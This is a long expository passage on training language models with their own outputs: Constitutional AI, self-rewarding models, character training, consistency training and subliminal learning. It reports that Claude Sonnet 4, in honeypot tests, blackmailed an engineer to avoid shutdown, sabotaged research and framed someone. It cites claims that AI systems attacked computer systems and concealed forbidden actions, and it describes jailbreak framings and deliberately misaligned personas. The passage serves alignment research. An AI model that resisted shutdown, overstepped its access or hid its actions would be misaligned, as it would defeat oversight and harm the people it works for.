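The best-known version of this method dates from 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with an assistant that they had trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. They wanted to make it harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and followed these steps:

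1. Give the assistant a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and sample its answer.
2. Ask it to identify what is harmful about the answer, and sample a critique.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and sample a revision.
4. Repeat the critique and revision with other principles drawn at random, up to four revisions per prompt.
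5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
6. Have the fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt, and ask a "feedback model" which one better fits a random principle.
7. Train a preference model, which scores answers, on these verdicts and on human judgements of helpfulness. Use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The researchers used 182,831 harmful prompts, most of them written by a model. The first revision removed most of the harmful content in nearly every case. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score, though the difference was harder to notice when reading them.

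Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison probably favors the method slightly, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request over evasive ones, while the earlier labelers had tended to prefer evasive answers. With too much training, the assistant responded to most hostile prompts with boilerplate, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

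When Bai and colleagues skipped the written critiques and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large models did about as well. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed were still generally less harmful than the original responses. It seems that a large model mostly needs to be asked to revise, and that its critique is a poor guide to why the revision improved.

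Under a strict definition, the training signal in Constitutional AI doesn't come from the model's own outputs. The helpful assistant wrote the revisions, but the researchers used them to finetune a separate pretrained model. The feedback model was also separate, and people provided the helpfulness labels. Still, a developer could run the same steps with one model in every role.

### From a verdict to an update

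The feedback model doesn't have to write anything. It reads the two answers, labelled (A) and (B), and the researchers take the probabilities it gives to the two labels and rescale them to sum to one. A preference model of the usual kind gives each answer a score s and predicts that A wins with probability

σ(s_A − s_B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If the feedback model prefers A with probability p, the preference model's loss is lowest when

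s_A − s_B = log(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.7, the gap between the scores is 0.85. If the developer rounds p up to 1, no finite gap is large enough, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the unrounded probabilities. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers the feedback model preferred with probability 0.7 were the better ones about 70% of the time.

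Letting the feedback model reason before its verdict made it more accurate but made its probabilities too extreme. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the winner's label then had a probability close to 1. The researchers therefore clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%. This caps the gap in the formula at 0.41, whereas a probability of 99% would give 4.60. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1, the capped gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.5, and the uncapped one multiplies them by 99. Consistent with this, the researchers found that assistants trained without the cap gave more extreme responses.

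### Models that reward themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to each instruction and score them itself. They trained the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers, then repeated the process with the updated model.

The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

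−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, and β controls how strongly the loss holds π near π₀. The loss falls as π favours the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than π₀ did.

After three rounds, Llama 2 70B scored above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. It also became a better judge, which is the more lasting finding because those other models are long out of date. The model uses the same weights to write and judge, so training on answers can change its verdicts too, but won't necessarily improve them. An assistant that learned to flatter authors might also judge flattery more leniently.

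The judge still worked from human-written text. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the scoring prompt, which awards up to five points. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, addressing a substantial part of the question, and covering its basic elements usefully, so a flattering review of a weak story could earn all three.

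Later work mostly tries to make the judge more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the original method did poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trains the judge first on example judgements and then on preferences between judgements. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a 2024 survey, describes a simpler technique of sampling several scores from the judge and averaging them.

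Written principles have also become much longer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It is 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. Anthropic uses the document in both supervised and reinforcement learning, but warns in it that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

### What the principle adds

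A model's verdict on an answer can disagree with its probability of writing that answer, because the verdict comes from completing a different text, which contains the answer and a question about it. The principle determines that question.

The flattering assistant opens with praise nine times in ten. Suppose that when asked which review describes the story's faults more accurately, it picks the critical one with probability 0.8. If the developer turns this verdict into a reward as above, with a KL penalty of weight β, the best new policy has

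odds of criticism = (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the probability of criticism rises from 0.10 to 0.31, and with β = 0.5 it rises to 0.64. If the question is instead which review the author would enjoy more, and the model picks the critical one with probability 0.05, then with β = 1 the probability of criticism falls to 0.006. The update reverses direction even though the model and the reviews are the same. If the model is indifferent between the reviews, the principle has no effect.

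The principles contain little information. At roughly one bit per letter, 16 principles of 150 letters each come to about 2,400 bits. Bai and colleagues used them to label 182,831 pairs of answers, so the principles cannot have contained the labels. The feedback model produced the labels from what it had learned in pretraining about harm, politeness and the law, with a few worked examples from the researchers to show the format. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, though the researchers did expect it to make the revisions more varied.

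This limits the method in the same way that the sun-poem test limited coherence. If the model has no usable concept of a story's faults, the sentence "describes the faults more accurately" cannot give it one.

### How good the judge has to be

People often justify self-judging by saying that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. This is clearly true for some tasks, such as factoring, where checking the factors of 8,051 is much easier than finding them. A model judging an answer also sees all of it, while a model writing one commits to each token before the later ones exist.

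But the judge doesn't actually have to be better than the writer. Suppose that a model answers correctly with probability p, and that when one of two sampled answers is right and the other wrong, it picks the right one with probability q. The chosen answer is then correct with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + 2p(1 − p)(q − ½)

This improves accuracy whenever q is above one half. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, accuracy rises from 30% to 43%. With p = 0.02 and the same q, it rises only from 2% to 3.2%, because most pairs contain no correct answer to pick.

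The relevant q is the judge's accuracy on the model's own mixed pairs. A judge can score well on a general test of judging and still have a low q on these pairs. If a model tends to prefer its usual mistake to the correct answer, q is below one half on the questions where it makes that mistake, and training on its verdicts reinforces the mistake.

Bai and colleagues tested how well models judge replies separately from how well they write them. Models could pick the better reply well over 90% of the time on 221 pairs that researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The team then wrote 217 harder pairs. On the combined set, larger models were more accurate, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Reasoning before choosing helped large models significantly, and averaging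 over five samples of reasoning helped a little more.

These scores don't measure the gap between how well the models judge and how well they write, because nobody scored the same models' own replies to the same prompts on the same scale. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* leaves to future work the question of how a model's answers to a problem relate to its judgements of it.

The wifi example shows a different kind of gap. The assistant gave the advice, but when asked what was wrong with it, replied that it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The assistant could already identify the problem, but its training had rewarded only helpfulness. Self-critique has an advantage in such cases because it only has to elicit a judgement the model can already make. Flattery may be similar, if the assistant can identify the faults in a story but leaves them out of its feedback. In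 mathematics, by contrast, a model that gets a problem wrong often can't identify why, which may be one reason the original self-rewarding method did poorly there.

### Preference for familiar text

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. To measure it cleanly, researchers would need pairs of equally good answers, one from each of two models, with both models judging every pair in both orders. Otherwise, a model might prefer its own answers because they are better.

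In self-rewarding training, the model being trained writes both answers, so a uniform bonus for its own work would cancel out, but a preference for the answer that sounds more typical of it would not. Suppose the judge's log-odds of preferring one answer are the sum of its opinion of the content and b times the log-odds that it would write that answer rather than the other. The assistant's opinion favours criticism by log 4, or 1.39, and its writing habits favour praise by log 9, or 2.20. If b is above 0.63, the judge picks the flattering review despite the principle.

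If b is positive and the judge's verdict doesn't otherwise depend on the answer's content, the update is ordinary sharpening. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this case, using the answer's log-probability as the only reward. A developer can check for this problem by comparing verdicts with log-probabilities. If the verdicts nearly always favour the more likely answer, the principle is probably adding little.

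### Open Character Training

Constitutions can also describe a personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of a method that AI companies use to shape their assistants' personalities. They trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas. Some concerned style, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant personas. Others concerned values, including a "loving" persona, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Another was sycophantic.

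For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease", and then trained the model in two stages.

In the preference stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the statements and answered prompts in character. The student answered the same prompts without the statements. DPO then trained the student to prefer GLM's answers to its own. This stage is distillation because the preferred answers came from another model, even though the rejected ones came from the student.

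In the introspection stage, the student produced its own training data. It wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts about itself, such as one requesting a long biography covering its character, beliefs and values. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, writing both sides in the same persona. The researchers then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 transcripts. Only this stage used the student's own outputs as the training signal, and it depended on a persona that GLM had already helped to install.

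It is unclear why the introspection stage works. The transcripts come with no reward or ranking, and training on unfiltered samples changes nothing on average if the prompts and sampling settings are the same in generation and training. Either some difference between generation and training matters, or the effect comes from training repeatedly on a finite sample. Maiya and colleagues speculate that the transcripts teach details of the character beyond the original statements, and suggest testing this by varying the amount, diversity and source of the data. Training on the same number of transcripts from GLM would be especially informative, because the benefit could come from more text about the persona, whichever model wrote it.

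### Character and role-play

Asking a model about its personality is unreliable, so the researchers looked at which traits it chose. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the model had chosen. After 25,000 such choices, the researchers ranked the traits with Elo scores, as in chess.

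The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving persona. The models also developed stronger preferences overall, and they avoided traits opposed to the persona even though the statements described only desired traits. For example, both the loving and flourishing personas made Llama less inclined to choose arrogance.

The rise in agreement is good evidence that the training changed more than a few phrases. It is weaker evidence about what a model can teach itself, because all three students had learned from the same teacher's answers and that teacher judged the choices. The figure also covers both stages together.

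The researchers also tested whether the persona was more than role-play. To 500 prompts, they added instructions telling the model to drop any act and respond as its real self. They tried eight such instructions, and a separate classifier predicted the persona from each reply. Models that had only a system prompt describing the persona often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering vectors preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned models stayed in character most reliably on average, and did so more reliably after both training stages than after the preference stage alone.

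In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, and how often GLM found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
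| "Tell me more", preference stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| "Tell me more", both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than preference stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |

The top two rows are the best evidence for the own-output stage, because they compare models with and without it and don't rely on GLM as a judge. The last two rows are less convincing because the trained models had learned from GLM's answers, so a GLM judge biased towards its own style would favour them over the untrained models. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies, but this doesn't remove a bias towards familiar text. They acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

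If role-play means following an instruction to act a part, the trained personas are not role-play, because they are the model's default and no such instruction is present. This also makes the comparison with system prompts somewhat unequal. An order to stop role-playing contradicts a system prompt that assigns a role, but a fine-tuned model has no assigned role to abandon. The tests measure how persistent a manner of speaking is, and an assistant can stay sarcastic under pressure without having any aim that its sarcasm serves.

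Scores on general-knowledge tests support the same conclusion. The flourishing persona is supposed to be candid, but after training on it, Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. Llama's fell from 45.9% to 42.9%, and Gemma's hardly changed. The researchers describe the misaligned persona as the only one with notable losses, but Qwen's drop with the flourishing persona is more than four times the standard error of either score. A model can apparently learn to sound more candid while its answers become less accurate.

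### Which training carried over

A persona that persists in conversation may not affect what a model does when it acts on its own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed him. Across honeypots for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

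The researchers fine-tuned it on different sets of text and repeated the tests:

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the model behaved well | 15% |
| The same, written under an ethical instruction | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

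Training on good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little. The dataset in the third row covered the same kind of situation, but the model wrote its responses under an added instruction. The most effective instruction told it to oppose deception, work openly and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so this was context distillation on sampled text. The model declined the temptation in both datasets, but with the instruction it more often explained its ethical reasons. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

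The advice dataset resembled the tests much less. In each conversation, a user described a dilemma, such as whether to give automated systems more authority over a power grid, and Claude discussed it. Claude had no tools, and the decision was the user's. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, where direct honeypot training had brought little benefit. Similarly, honeypot training brought the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after the researchers had changed their methods.

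Self-revision accounted for most of the effect of the advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a draft under an instruction to follow the constitution, reviewed the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and then rewrote its response. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training. Omitting an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%. The draft was already written under the instruction, so revision added something that the instruction had not.

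A judge with the same weakness as the writer was much less useful. When the researchers filtered the honeypot transcripts with the preference model from their usual training, the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think this preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations. Whether a judge can correct a goal it shares with the writer is a harder question, which belongs under latent goals.

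Kutasov and colleagues also gave pretrained models further training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. A large, carefully made set cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the documents were related to blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding irrelevant tools and more varied instructions to the reinforcement learning tasks also helped, but less.

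### How much of this used the model's own outputs

Claude Sonnet 4 trained on advice it had written and revised itself, and on honeypot responses it had written under an instruction. In both cases, the training signal came from its own outputs with added text. People supplied the constitution, the instructions and the design of the process, but no stronger model demonstrated the behavior.

The other parts of the training fit the definition less well. The preference model was a separate scorer. Language models wrote the documents and stories, but the writer was often a finished Claude and the student a pretrained model, which makes this distillation. The reinforcement learning rewards were not based purely on the model's own probabilities. So the most striking result, from the advice dataset, came from the training closest to an own-output signal.

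It may generalise less well than these results suggest. The researchers tried many versions of their data and chose among them partly by their honeypot results, so the lowest rates are probably somewhat optimistic, even though the honeypots were absent from the training text. The separate assessment is a useful check, but it too covers a limited range of situations.

Anthropic's later view is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This suggests that developers cannot yet count on finding a dataset that generalises, or on their tests to reveal when they haven't. It is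 still consistent with the advice experiment, in which one dataset generalised where another had failed.

This is difficult partly because a model that behaves well in training can behave in many different ways elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. In the flattering assistant example, training on the same candid reviews could make one model honest and another merely blunt.

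Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. The difference remained when the researchers added high-quality examples of the assistant answering in line with the constitution, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

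## Consistency across prompts, in outputs and in activations

Claude's answers about its own views changed with the wording of the question. Consistency training targets such differences. The developer pairs a plain prompt with a copy that adds an irrelevant cue, then trains the model to treat the altered prompt as it treats the plain one. For the flattering assistant, the plain prompt might be a story, and the altered prompt might add "I wrote this" before the same story.

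This is roughly the reverse of context distillation, which trains the student to act as if some missing text were present. Here the student learns to act as if some text in its prompt were absent.

### Two losses

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two versions. In the output version, the original model π₀ answers the plain prompt x, and the developer trains the model to give that same answer y to the altered prompt x̃:

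L_output(θ) = −log π_θ(y | x̃), with y sampled from π₀(· | x)

Averaged over sampled answers, this equals KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x̃)) plus a constant. Suppose the assistant opens with criticism 40% of the time when it sees only the story, and 10% of the time when the user adds "I wrote this". Training raises the 10% towards 40% but no higher, so the assistant would still open with praise 60% of the time, as it does when it sees only the story.

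The activation version doesn't use answers at all. If h_θ(x)[l, t] is the list of activations after layer l at token position t, the loss is

L_activation(θ) = average over l and t of ‖h_θ(x̃)[l, t] − h_θ₀(x)[l, t]‖²

where θ₀ are the original weights and the double bars give the length of a list of numbers. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Training at every position was unstable.

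Only the output loss is an own-output signal, but the activation loss is a useful comparison.

Matching outputs leaves the middle layers largely unconstrained, as the results on identifiability showed. The activation loss is also limited, since even at zero it guarantees a match only for the first token of the answer. When computing later tokens, the model can still draw on the cue's positions, which the loss doesn't cover.

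Before training, Irpan and colleagues simulated a perfect match by copying activations from the plain prompt into the model while it read the altered prompt. When they did this at every layer and prompt position, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to 65%. Activation training later raised it to only 64% in the same model, perhaps partly because the training covers fewer positions.

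### Flattery and harmful requests

For flattery, the researchers used multiple-choice questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong option. They trained on some question sets and tested on another. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, using the best run for each method:

| Model | No training | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
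| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation training barely helped, and accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%.

The source of the training answers also mattered. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, cut its accuracy on unaltered questions to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% when it was trained on its own answers.

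The second experiment used harmful requests. The plain prompt was a request that the model refused, and the altered prompt put the same request in a framing that got the model to comply. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two test sets, were very different from those on flattery:

| Training | Complied with harmful requests | Answered benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
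| Activation | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output training prevented far more harmful answers, but it also made the model refuse more requests it should have answered. The benign test had only 191 prompts, all chosen because they look harmful, so the loss in ordinary use is probably smaller. The researchers picked each run by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and some milder versions of output training reduced helpfulness less. Activation training did not easily match output training's drop in compliance at any setting they tried.

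Output training also reduced compliance more than activation training did on all four Gemma models. Activation training did best on the two Gemma 2 models, where it cut average compliance by more than half, compared with less than a third on the two Gemma 3 models. One weakness of activation training is that some framings add text after the request, leaving few shared tokens at the end for the activation loss to act on.

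Irpan and colleagues expected activation training either to fail outright or to work much better than output training, because it constrains the computation more directly. They write that they were wrong.

### Similar answers from different internals

In an experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B against flattery and tracked both losses, output training improved the model's behaviour but increased the distance between activations. Activation training reduced that distance but barely lowered the output loss.

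The two methods got the model to avoid the user's wrong suggestion at nearly the same rate (74.0% and 73.3% in the table), but through different internal changes. A training signal from the model's own outputs changed the behaviour without making the model's activations on the two prompts more similar by this measure.

The measure is fairly crude, though. The activation loss compares the trained model with the original, so a general shift in activations on both prompts would raise it, even if the trained model now treated the two prompts more alike. The output loss is also demanding because it depends on every token of a sampled answer, while the flattery test depends only on which option the model picks.

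Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the test on the same model and added two more methods that match internal quantities. Training with any of the three internal methods also lowered the other two methods' losses, while output training mostly lowered only its own. In a middle layer, the average activation shifts caused by the internal methods pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (1 means the same direction). The average shift from output training was nearly unrelated to them.

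This support is weaker than it looks, because output training had hardly any effect on flattery in the main comparison on Gemma 3 4B. The user's suggestion raised the rate of wrong answers by 52.0 percentage points before output training and 52.4 after it. Different internal shifts are unsurprising if only one method worked. The original experiment is better evidence that the same behaviour can have different causes, because both methods worked there.

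In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin looked for a specific mechanism instead. Earlier work had found that a small circuit of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) carries a user's hint to the answer. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, including both of the ones above, then reset the circuit's activations to their values on the plain prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training, whereas resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

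The remaining errors still pass through the circuit, so all four methods seem to have left it in place and weakened its effect on the answer. However, most of these errors involved kinds of hint that were absent from training, so they are weaker evidence about the hint the models were trained on.

The circuit result can fit with the earlier ones, because two methods could change the activations in different directions and still weaken the same circuit. On both models, activation training mainly changed the layers before the circuit. Output training did the same on Gemma, but on Llama the layers after the circuit accounted for about a quarter of its effect.

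### Which signal is stronger

In later comparisons, neither method was consistently better. Averaged over five models, Gautam and colleagues found that activation training removed about 97% of the effect of a user's wrong suggestion, while output training removed only 5%. But when a user rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers twenty times in a row, output training nearly eliminated the model's distressed-sounding replies, while activation training made them more frequent. The researchers argue that most tokens in a long conversation have no plain counterpart, so the activation loss has little to match.

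Activation training has also done better than output training on models that write out long reasoning. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained attackers against each defended model and found activation training more robust in most cases. Output training has to teach the model to imitate an entire reasoning trace, whereas activation training acts on a handful of tokens just before the reasoning starts.

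The original form of output training, which uses a fixed set of answers, can be improved by having the model generate the answers during training. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model answers the altered prompt, and the original model scores each token of that answer given the plain prompt. The loss is reverse KL, as in on-policy context distillation. Across three models, the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer was 15.4% without training, 11.2% with the original form and 8.1% with the on-policy form. The original form also lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, while the on-policy form largely avoided such losses. The comparison did not include activation training.

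Another variant drops the demand that whole answers match. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, reward the model for giving the hinted answer equally often with and without the hint. If p is the rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it, each answer to the altered prompt earns

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, following the hint earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14. The reward disappears once the rates match. This leaves the model free to mention the hint in its reasoning. Ordinary output training made models mention it less, even on questions where the hint had changed their answer.

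Some of the benefit of output training may have little to do with consistency. Gupta and colleagues ran a control that used the same target answers and general instruction data but left out the hints. It reduced hint-following in Gemma two-thirds as much as output training did, but increased it in Llama.

### Spreading what the model already does

Both losses treat the model's response to the plain prompt as correct, so if that response is bad, training spreads it to altered prompts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. For harmful requests, they therefore kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain prompt and complied with the altered one. People still had to design those filters, choose the plain prompts and decide which cues were irrelevant.

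Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the starting model is bad. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in various ways and then applied consistency training. The figures are average changes in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points:

| Trained-in behaviour | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +10.0 | +18.8 |
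| Gaming the scoring of a task | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.5 | −17.2 |

Flattery rose in 18 of 20 runs with activation training and in 13 of 20 with output training, though the second result could be due to chance. The paper attributes the rise to plain-prompt answers that were often already flattering. This explanation is incomplete, because the plain prompt in the paper's example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which gives the model no opinion to agree with.

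The decline in the other two behaviours is also surprising. Africa and Mani suggest that flattery is a stable habit that produces similar praise each time, while score-gaming takes many forms that further training easily disrupts. In support of this, simply training models on their own most likely answers also reduced score-gaming, by 7.1 points, without increasing flattery.

Even with a good starting model, training a model to ignore cues can do harm, because a cue may be relevant. If an author says "I think the ending is rushed" and is right, a model that has learned to ignore such remarks loses a useful observation. Gupta and colleagues tested this with hints that named the correct answer, on questions that the models got wrong without a hint. After training, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones under all four methods. This is consistent with the losses, which a model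 can minimise by ignoring the hint. Using the correct answers to adjust the targets for output training didn't fix the problem, and in most cases it also weakened resistance to wrong hints.

The training can also generalize poorly to prompts unlike those it used. The same models had seen hints only before the question. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, activation training reduced how often the models followed wrong hints by less than a tenth, and output training made Llama follow them more often than before. Varying the hint's position during output training helped with hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit with a loss that rewards agreement across differently worded prompts. Llama models became more consistent on the wordings used in training, but the gain didn't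 carry over to new wordings and tasks.

For the assistant, a developer would first have to find a way of presenting stories that reliably gets candid reviews, and someone would have to read enough reviews to confirm that it does. The training pairs would also need to include authors' remarks that the assistant should take into account, with targets that reflect those remarks. Such targets can't be derived from the plain story alone using either loss.

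## Internal traits and capabilities behind matching outputs

As the two kinds of consistency training showed, similar outputs don't guarantee similar internals. Training on outputs can still change a model's internals in ways that nobody would guess from reading the training text. It can also remove every sign of a skill from the outputs while leaving the skill almost intact.

### A preference learned from numbers

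Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training text that has no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, follow the same basic procedure:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that refers to owls.
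3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student names owls more often than the original model does. The size of the effect varies a lot between traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on 100,000 number lists each. When the teacher was instructed to love cats, students named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, against 8% for the original model. Students of owl-loving teachers named owls as their favourite only 9% of the time, while students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson 65% of the time.

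Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that this is context distillation on unrelated questions, with the instruction as the context. The number lists are therefore an own-output signal with added text, like candid reviews from a self-teacher. The loss rewards the student only for continuing number lists as the teacher would, and has no term for animals.

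The lists still contain information about the instruction. Across datasets for four animals, the average negative log-probability per token under Qwen2.5-7B was 0.52 with the model's default system prompt and 0.41 with the true instruction. Hu and colleagues prove that, given unlimited and unfiltered samples, no other prompt would fit the lists better than the true one. They also approximately recovered the instruction. They replaced the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, trained these to predict the number lists, and asked the model to write out its system prompt. They then searched for the sentences that best fitted the data, and 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.

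### One gradient step from a shared start

It is still odd that learning to continue number lists should change an answer about animals. The usual explanation starts with a teacher that somebody has fine-tuned slightly, so that its weights are θ₀ + d, while the student still has the original weights θ₀. On any text, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J describes how each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

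Δθ = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d·Δθ = η‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative. The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs, in which case the student doesn't move.

Now suppose the teacher got its change from a small gradient step on some other loss, so that d = −ε∇L. To first order, the student's step changes that loss by

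∇L·Δθ = −(η/ε)‖Jd‖²

which is never positive. So the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at least no worse, even if the training text has nothing to do with it.

A small example shows why the shared start matters. Suppose a network has one trainable weight w and two outputs, h = 3w and z = 2w. The teacher starts at w = 1, and training on z moves w to 1.1, which also raises h from 3 to 3.3. A student that starts at w = 1 and learns only to match h will also end at w = 1.1, so its z rises from 2 to 2.2 like the teacher's. Now suppose a different student computes h = −3w and z = 2w and starts at w = −1, so its h is also 3. It can match the teacher's h of 3.3 by moving to w = −1.1, but its z then falls from −2 to −2.2, while the teacher's z rose.

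*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this transfer in networks where task outputs and a separate set of extra outputs read from the same hidden layers. The task signal has to pass through the extra outputs, which the student matches, and a matrix whose rank is at most the number of those outputs limits how much gets through. The experiments confirm that transfer requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, and that it improves with more extra outputs.

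*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the one-step theorem is a local result, so it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. A teacher that has moved further from its starting point gives a stronger signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

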